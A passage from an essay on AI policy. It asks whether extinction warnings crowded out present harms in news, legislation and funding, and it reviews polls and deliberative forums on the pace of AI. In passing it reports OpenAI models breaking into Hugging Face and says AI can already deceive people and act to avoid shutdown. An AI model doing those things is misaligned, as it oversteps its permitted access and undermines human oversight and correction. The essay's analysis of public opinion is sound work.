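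The case that extinction draws attention from present harms is strongest for environmental harm, since existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many articles. But right-leaning outlets, which wrote most about existential risk and least about the environment, may have had little interest in AI's carbon emissions anyway. In a narrower study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of articles, against 24.9% for left-leaning ones. This makes it harder still to see extinction as a substitute for other harms. The right-leaning outlets were often concerned with different problems, such as chatbots that favoured the left, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. An outlet's politics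 may affect which harms its readers hear about more than any competition between present and future harms does.

African outlets gave less attention to existential risk, and more to societal harms, than outlets in any other region. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries, and that misinformation campaigns like those Kenya has already suffered would do far more damage in the global South. Counting articles cannot settle this criticism, because it is about whose fears set the international agenda.

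Product news may take more coverage away from AI's present harms than talk of extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British press, in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

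Online searches also give little sign that extinction has captured people's attention. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023 but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. Search data are volatile, but here a present harm seems to have interested people in regulation when the warnings of 2023 had not.

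The evidence up to October 2024 therefore counts against the claim that talk of extinction pushed present harms out of the news. Both studies by Allaham and his colleagues end in that month, almost two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and company leaders began calling for a slowdown. The balance of coverage may have changed considerably since then.

### What legislators take up

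Legislators' time is scarcer than newspaper space, so talk of extinction could more plausibly distract a parliament than voters. Yet the laws and orders that followed the warnings of 2023 dealt largely with present harms. President Biden's October 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Congress has passed no comparable law on the loss of control over AI.

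California later passed laws on both. Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.

State committees on AI have paid even less attention to extinction. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that such committees had published and compared them with a large collection of research on AI's risks:

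| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones | 48% | None |

Most of these reports date from 2023 to 2025, when extinction was already a well-known worry, so that worry did not crowd out discussion of bias in these committees. Hopes for AI may have done so, since the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks and mentioned no risks in agriculture.

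The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 fits the complaint better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with frontier dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one with harms to society such as threats to democracy and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to national governments. The comparison is only partly convincing, because misinformation crosses borders as easily as a rogue AI would. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

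In 2023, Arvind Narayanan wanted urgent risks to get more weight. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals and weakening the groups that campaign on present harms. He thought neither had happened, because campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work, starting with Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

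The LessWrong essay that quotes him argues that, if anything, concern about present harms has drawn attention from extinction. According to the essay, the Trump administration and many in Congress came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, and so became less willing to hear about extinction. This is one observer's impression of Washington in 2025, and it would be as hard to test as the original complaint.

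Members of Congress have since discussed both kinds of danger together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 round table where one congressman worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another asked about AI-made pornography of real people, before the conversation turned to destruction. By September the emphasis had changed because of a series of cyber incidents. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that members of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers might lose control of their models. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a present harm to the company and a warning about stronger models, so it is hard to assign to either side of the debate.

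Concern about extinction could still weaken protections against present harms through a political bargain. Suppose Congress passed a law on frontier models and, to win the companies' support, barred states from regulating AI. Californians might then be better protected from a rogue superintelligence but lose their state's law on companion chatbots. The record since 2023 doesn't rule this out, but it is evidence against the simpler claim that legislators have ignored present harms because they were thinking about extinction.

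### Where the money goes

The claim that talk of extinction diverts research money is the least tested, and early grants give it little support. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the group. Ford also gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, about as much as Open Philanthropy had given for work on AI risk by the end of 2021.

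Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the decisions of August 2023 may be weak evidence of the effect of that spring's warnings. It is also unclear where the money for research on extinction would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy has also funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the money it moved to AI safety may well have otherwise gone to mosquito nets rather than to studies of biased software. That would still divert money from relieving present suffering, though not from the work that critics of AI usually have in mind.

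One suggestive case is Britain's publicly funded AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the alarm about AI in 2023. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, one of the main present harms. But the government gave crime and national security as its priorities, and it made the change three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive caution about AI at a summit in Paris. American policy may have influenced ministers more than concern about extinction did.

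*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still lists funding among the questions the Zurich experiments leave open. Researchers could compare grants before and after 2023, but they would also have to find out what each donor and ministry would have paid for instead.

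## What the public says it wants

Häggström wanted "a solid majority of the world's population" to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. No one has polled the whole world, but pollsters have often surveyed Americans about AI, and most say it is moving too fast. The polls are much less clear about what people would give up to slow it down.

### The pace of AI

In February 2026 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure.

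The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

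Between the two polls, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. The comparison is inexact because Pew let people say they were not sure, while the later poll left almost nobody undecided. Among Pew respondents who had a view, 75% said AI was moving too quickly. So concern may have slipped a little, or people who were unsure in February may have chosen "about right" when pressed. Either way, the summer's events do not seem to have alarmed many more people.

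Other polls give a wider range. In May, the Economist and YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of 1,502 registered voters thought so in September. A new group launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, commissioned that poll. A sponsor who favours tougher rules had no reason to want the lowest figure, so the difference probably comes from the wording or the sample.

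People can also mean very different things by "too fast." Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He and someone who fears human extinction might both say that AI is moving too fast, but a pause in training frontier models would do little for the driver, because self-driving trucks don't require superintelligence.

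### Superintelligence

The most detailed poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published it in October 2025, in the same month as the statement calling for a prohibition. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI before answering. "Expert-level AI" would work as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI, and "superhuman AI" is more or less superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* give the main results, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the rest:

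| How developers should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 17% | 30% |
| Build it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Positions in between | 22% | 16% |
| Build it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the first two answers about superhuman AI. These answers are quite different, since a person who gives the second would welcome superintelligence from a developer who had solved the safety problem. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

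The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so the descriptions are worth checking for bias. They fairly mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". But respondents also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Some researchers do think so, but others strongly disagree, so that sentence may have made a few people more cautious.

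The same survey bears on Bostrom's case for moving quickly, which depends on people wanting much longer lives. When the pollsters listed curing diseases as a benefit of expert-level AI, 83% called it a good reason to build the technology. For superhuman AI they listed "ending disease, aging, and death", and only 58% called that a good reason, while 22% called it a bad one. Many people evidently want cures for diseases but are less sure they want an end to aging and death, though Bostrom could reply that they would change their minds in old age.

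Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64% to 58% does not show that opposition has weakened, because the second survey covered voters instead of all adults and asked a blunter question.

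### How wording moves the answer

Polls about a subject that few people have thought through are sensitive to the choices on offer. An early survey shows what a fairly full set of choices looks like. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 396 American voters and 118 AI researchers, "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" Each person had to pick one of four answers:

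- accelerate AI progress
- keep the current rate
- slow it down
- pause it indefinitely

Voters were significantly more likely than the researchers to want AI slowed or paused. The question separates people who want a slower pace from people who want a halt, which "too fast" does not. But the question covered only risks, and respondents answered it after rating 18 ways AI might do harm, from biased hiring to extinction, and no ways it might do good. That probably raised support for caution in both groups, but it cannot easily explain the gap between them, since the researchers had read the same list. The researchers may not have been typical of their field, however, because only 120 of the 8,000 Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed agreed to take part.

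A poll from June 2026 gives the clearest view of how much the alternatives matter. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and had them choose between policies in pairs. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI that helps to make bioweapons or evades human control. Under the "ban", nobody could build a system more powerful than existing ones until research had proved that it would be safe. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

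| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

A campaigner could cite the second row to say that Americans want to ban stronger AI by nearly four to one, and an opponent could cite the third to say that they reject a ban by three to one. Both results come from the same people on the same day, and they fit a single ranking, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The wording of each question determined which part of that ranking it revealed.

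In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show that they can control them. This resembles the ban, which only 21% preferred to guardrails, but the ban would also cover models that are more powerful than today's without being smarter than people at everything. Respondents may also have assumed that guardrails against "evading human control" would have the same effect as a ban. It is unclear whether they would, because a law could let developers train whatever they liked and add the protections afterwards. Many people who say AI is moving too fast may therefore have chosen a policy that would not slow it down.

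Questions that ask people only whether they support a policy also fail to show which policy they would choose. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Someone can sensibly prefer either policy to what companies are doing now. Similarly, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a large majority for the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and outlaw superintelligence, but voters who back the bill might still prefer a milder one.

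In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). But the alternative was to go fast and accept mistakes, which hardly anyone would say they wanted. Fox News offered a better reason for speed in December 2025, when it asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten still preferred the careful approach, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Voters therefore seem far less persuaded by the race argument than many politicians are.

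Voters still care about rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage over giving developers freedom to innovate. They may want the United States to stay ahead by restricting rivals, through measures such as export controls, rather than by developing AI faster.

The wording of a question can even change whether older or younger people appear more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. When Pew asked instead what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, against 37% of those aged 50 and over.

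### Who should decide

Most Americans do not want AI companies to decide alone, but they disagree about who should. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a very close second, and the companies fourth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed voters and researchers, and over half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage most of the risk. About 26% of the voters chose the companies. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred safety standards set by the federal government to those set by companies, by 62% to 24%.

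None of these questions shows that people want to make the decision themselves. Gold reports that voters in both parties wanted the American public to decide the future of AI, but the alternative was billionaires in Silicon Valley, and voters would prefer almost anyone to them. Respondents who chose "the public" may have wanted a referendum, a decision by Congress, or just someone other than the billionaires.

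People also distrust the institutions they want to take charge. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Yet in the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. These views are consistent, since people can want more regulation and still doubt that the government will do it well.

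Distrust of government may make people less willing to support strong measures on AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in a 2023 survey of Americans that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI or banning some kinds of it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, so they do not show that a more trusted government would win more support for a slowdown.

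Confidence in the government also follows the party in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI well. By February 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats doubted it. This is a good reason to make any body that decides on the pace of AI somewhat independent of the president, since the losing party's supporters may otherwise distrust it after each election.

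### Opinion outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to what the world wants. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Americans were among the most worried, with 50% more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

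China was not among those 25 countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But the gap is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

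Neither survey included a question about superintelligence, and someone who likes a translation app may still not want a machine that could replace humanity. Even so, nobody can take Häggström's worldwide majority for granted. People in countries with few doctors may have more to gain from AI, so a global vote could favour developers more than an American one would.

### How much people care

A common view can have little effect if few people vote on it. The September poll that Gold describes asked voters about 13 issues, and AI came last. A member of Congress who ignored the half of voters who think AI is moving too fast would probably lose few of their votes, but one who took on the industry could face the kind of campaign that Bores faced.

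Voters may also worry about the effects of AI without naming AI as the issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in several major races before the midterm elections. Someone angry about a new data centre nearby might tell a pollster that her main concern is the cost of electricity. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that its low rank may not last.

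Defenders of the industry can argue that people would not be adopting AI so quickly if they really wanted it to slow down. Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day.

But opinion of AI has worsened while its use has grown. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after improving for two years, with the largest decline among young adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48% of those who used it daily. The share who said AI made them angry had risen from 19% to 30% in under two years.

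People can also use a tool and want its makers to slow down, just as someone who drives to work can vote for a lower speed limit. Pew's respondents were far more likely to say that chatbots helped their productivity than hurt it. They seem to like what AI does for them now but dislike where they think it is heading.

### Whether the public knows enough to decide

Technology executives like to repeat a remark they attribute to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. Historians have found no evidence that he said it, but the point is reasonable, because people are bad at imagining inventions they have never seen. Few people in 2021 would have asked for ChatGPT, and more than a billion now use it or its competitors. The public may undervalue superintelligence for the same reason.

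The remark is about inventing things, though, and nobody is proposing that voters design AI models. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned hard against it, and voters turned it down. Voters did not need to know how to build a car to decide how fast cars should go, because they had seen what cars did to pedestrians. Their decision also shows that the public does not always choose the cautious option. Superintelligence is harder to judge because nobody has yet seen what it does.

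The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a more general objection in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that most voters know very little about politics, understandably, because learning takes effort and a single vote almost never changes a result. But he thinks ignorant voters harm other people, and compares them to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The defendant has a right not to lose his freedom that way, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to have an incompetent body make important decisions for them. He wants societies to consider giving more influence to people who know more.

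One method he discusses needs no exam at the polling station. Officials would ask everyone what they want, test what they know and record facts such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had been well informed. Bryson Gillette's survey allows a crude version of this, because it included a quiz on what AI can already do:

| Quiz score | Share of adults | Never build superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | Build it through normal business or as fast as possible |
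|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| Low | 15% | 49% | 23% |

On these figures, a better-informed public would be more cautious, which counts against the view that people oppose superintelligence only because they do not understand AI. But the quiz was not neutral, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knows those things has heard some of the case against superintelligence. High scorers were also older and more likely to have a degree, which may explain part of the difference.

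Another measure of knowledge gives the opposite result. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and 52% among those who worked in AI. Perhaps these people understand the technology better than a quiz can measure, or perhaps they overrate their knowledge and earn their living from AI. Whoever chose between the two measures would largely determine the result, and Estlund raises much the same difficulty about letting experts rule.

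Brennan's argument also doesn't support leaving the decision to companies. He holds that whoever makes an important decision must be competent and act in good faith. A court would dismiss even the best-informed juror who stood to earn billions from the verdict. So even if voters know too little to decide, executives may also be unfit because they have so much to gain.

### Aims and means

A common reply to Brennan is that citizens do not need expert knowledge, because their job is to choose society's aims. Officials and experts then work out how to achieve them. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano developed this view in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Plato compared democracy to a ship on which sailors who know nothing about navigation fight over the helm. On Christiano's view, the passengers choose the port and the navigator chooses the route.

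The demand "do not build superintelligence yet" is a hard case for this division. If people make it because they want to stay alive, it is a means to that end, and may be a bad one. Whether a delay would make them safer depends on how far behind other developers are and on what safety researchers could learn in the extra time. If a delay only gave the lead to a more reckless developer, it would leave the voters who insisted on it less safe.

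Other people make the demand for its own sake. They may not want to share the world with machines far more capable than they are, even if the machines behave well. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61% thought that the transformation of human society and values was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. People could still hold that objection if AI passed every possible safety test, and no computer scientist is in a position to correct it.

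Most people who say "not yet" probably mean something in between and want proof of safety first. How much proof to demand depends partly on how much risk they would accept and for what benefits. Citizens and their representatives have set standards of this kind before. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to provide substantial evidence that a new drug works before they could sell it, and left scientists at the Food and Drug Administration to assess the drugs. Legislators could similarly decide how sure developers must be that they can control a system before they build it, and let specialists judge whether a particular developer has met that standard.

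Under this arrangement, voters would still need to understand some facts. A sensible limit on risk depends on what people would lose by waiting, and a limit in one country may do little if developers elsewhere ignore it. But voters can learn such facts from experts and still make the choice themselves.

### First answers and considered opinions

People will often answer a question they have never thought about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third of them gave an opinion.

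Americans' general opinions about AI seem fairly firm, since separate polls seven months apart found almost the same share who thought it was moving too fast. Opinions about particular policies seem much less firm. The voters and researchers in the 2023 survey took about ten minutes to answer 36 questions about harms, two about policy and a page about themselves. They therefore spent an average of roughly 16 seconds at most on each harm or policy question, including whether humanity should halt AI.

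A considered opinion is one that people hold after learning about an issue and discussing it. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich argued in *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991) that people have reached a real judgement when their views are stable and consistent and they accept the consequences. By that test, "slow down, even if it delays breakthroughs" is only a start, because a breakthrough is an abstraction. A harder question is whether someone would accept ten more years without a cure for Alzheimer's disease if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. A person whose mother has the disease might change their answer or hold it with more conviction.

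The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland usually gives people a short briefing and arguments from both sides before asking what they would do. After the program surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans were wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". Respondents still answer alone, however, and cannot question an expert or hear from a neighbour who disagrees, as people can in the deliberative forums that some governments and companies have organised.

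More information does not guarantee a wiser answer. Whoever writes the briefing can slant it, and an hour with a persuasive speaker made a Harvard audience more worried about extinction. But discussion can reveal the reasons behind a first answer. For example, 30% of Americans told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. Presumably some of them object to it however safe it is, while others doubt that anyone could make it safe. Telling the two groups apart would require showing them good evidence of safety, if there were any, and asking again.

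## Consultations run so far

AI companies, governments and universities have tried to find out what people think about AI when given time to consider it. Some consultations gathered a few dozen people in a room, and the largest involved online interviews with more than 80,000. The companies mostly asked how their products should behave, and nobody has yet let participants decide how fast to build stronger models.

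### How a deliberative forum works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot. They usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw a smaller group from those who accept, so that the members roughly match the population in age, sex, education and region. Belgium sent out 16,000 invitations to fill 60 places on its panel on AI, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). Nobody, including lobbyists, can volunteer or campaign for a seat. But most people decline these invitations, so an assembly on AI may have too many members who were already interested in AI.

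A deliberative poll brings together hundreds of people for a shorter time and measures their opinions before and after. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies, a website on digital participation. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University helps Meta run its public forums. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how the forum of October 2023 worked:

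1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join online discussions. About a third said yes.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would only answer surveys.
3. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
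4. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and intervened when people were rude.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.
6. Participants and the control group then answered a second survey.

A total of 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 members of the control group completed both surveys. The control group helped separate the effect of the discussions from other causes of opinion change. A chatbot scandal in the news that week, for example, would have reached both groups, so the organisers could attribute only a difference between the groups to the discussions.

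Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first surveyed joined the forum. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for traits such as age and education, and consider them valid for each country's whole population. This adjustment can correct for having too many graduates, but not for the missing views of people who didn't want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The organisers also had a lot of influence, because participants rated only the 38 proposals on the organisers' list.

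### The main exercises

None of these results bound a company or a government:

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Who set the agenda | Could they discuss the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution for a chatbot | 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | 2023 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | OpenAI, with some choice for the teams | No |
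| Forum on chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta | No |
| People's Panel on AI | November 2023 | 11 people from England | Connected by Data, a campaign group | Yes, if they chose to |
| Citizens' panel on AI | February to May 2024 | 60 Belgians | Belgium's foreign ministry | In principle |
| Forum on AI agents | October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | Meta | No |
| Deliberation on Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | 254 Americans | Stanford | No |
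| Industry-wide forum on AI agents | November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Six companies and Stanford | No |
| Citizens' assembly on AI | November 2025 | 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland | EPFL, a Swiss university | In principle |
| AI-led interviews | December 2025 | 80,508 users of Claude | Anthropic | Only if they brought it up |

### What the companies asked

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Employees wrote the early versions. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They voted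 on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Of the 1,127 statements they contributed, 275 remained after the organisers removed those they considered duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and a statement needed support in both to enter the constitution. Its score was

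(share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and pass, while one supported by 95% of the first group and 60% of the second would score 0.57 and fail, despite majority support in both. This rule protects a minority from the majority, but it also removes whatever people seriously disagree about. The rejected statements included one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. People also disagree about how much risk to accept for a cure for ageing, so the rule would probably leave that question unanswered.

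About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained two small research models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on nine measures, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the difference as small.

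The exercise did not accommodate participants who thought Anthropic should stop building stronger models. The organisers asked for rules for a chatbot, and moderators removed statements that a constitution could not implement, such as one about keeping AI from people with criminal records. They would presumably have removed an objection to the next model too. Participants also did not talk to one another or question experts, so the exercise was closer to an elaborate opinion poll than to deliberation. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because the task had confused people in earlier trials.

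On 25 May 2023, five days before the statement on extinction that Sam Altman signed was published, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) presents the experiments as a step towards democratic processes for overseeing AGI "and, ultimately, superintelligence". The suggested questions were much narrower, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and what sort of person it should draw when a user asks for a picture of a CEO. Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only the behaviour of models, because OpenAI could test changes to that. It acknowledged that other matters, such as how to share AI's benefits, could also be decided democratically. OpenAI said the results would not be binding, "at least for now".

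OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned. One team had Americans write guidelines for how a chatbot should answer questions about sensitive subjects, including vaccines, and over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike supported every guideline. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes the public can settle harder questions, but many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that consultations may need to be repeated, which would work for a chatbot's rules but not for an irreversible decision.

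OpenAI said it would form a team to build public input into its models. The political scientist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta has held forums regularly since 2022, when it consulted people about climate misinformation and about harassment in virtual reality. The 2023 forum covered questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, remember past conversations or take part in a romantic relationship. After the weekend forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact had risen in all four countries, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. An hour with Nate Soares, by contrast, made a Harvard audience more worried. We can't infer from either result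 what informed people think about AI in general, because one group was briefed on chatbot features and the other attended a conversation about extinction.

In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash jointly consulted people about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Civil society groups and academics checked the participants' briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step.

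Meta held another forum that month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results, which covered, among other topics, who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different places. None of the guiding questions Meta lists for its forums is about who should decide whether to build superintelligence, although the company has had a division called Superintelligence Labs since 2025. Meta says the forums "inform" its products and policies. Its clearest example is mute assist, a tool it added after the forum on harassment. The tool automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces.

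In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had done so, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had brought this any closer, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their values. Claude then sorted the answers. The most common concern was AI's unreliability, raised by 26.7%, followed by its effect on jobs and the economy, at 22.3%. Poor governance came up in 14.7% of interviews and existential risk in 6.7%.

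These percentages count only what people brought up, so someone who fears extinction but talked only about her job would not be counted in the last figure. The participants were also active users of Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Anthropic acknowledges that both may have made the answers more positive. Each person was interviewed alone by an AI and did not hear what the other 80,507 participants said.

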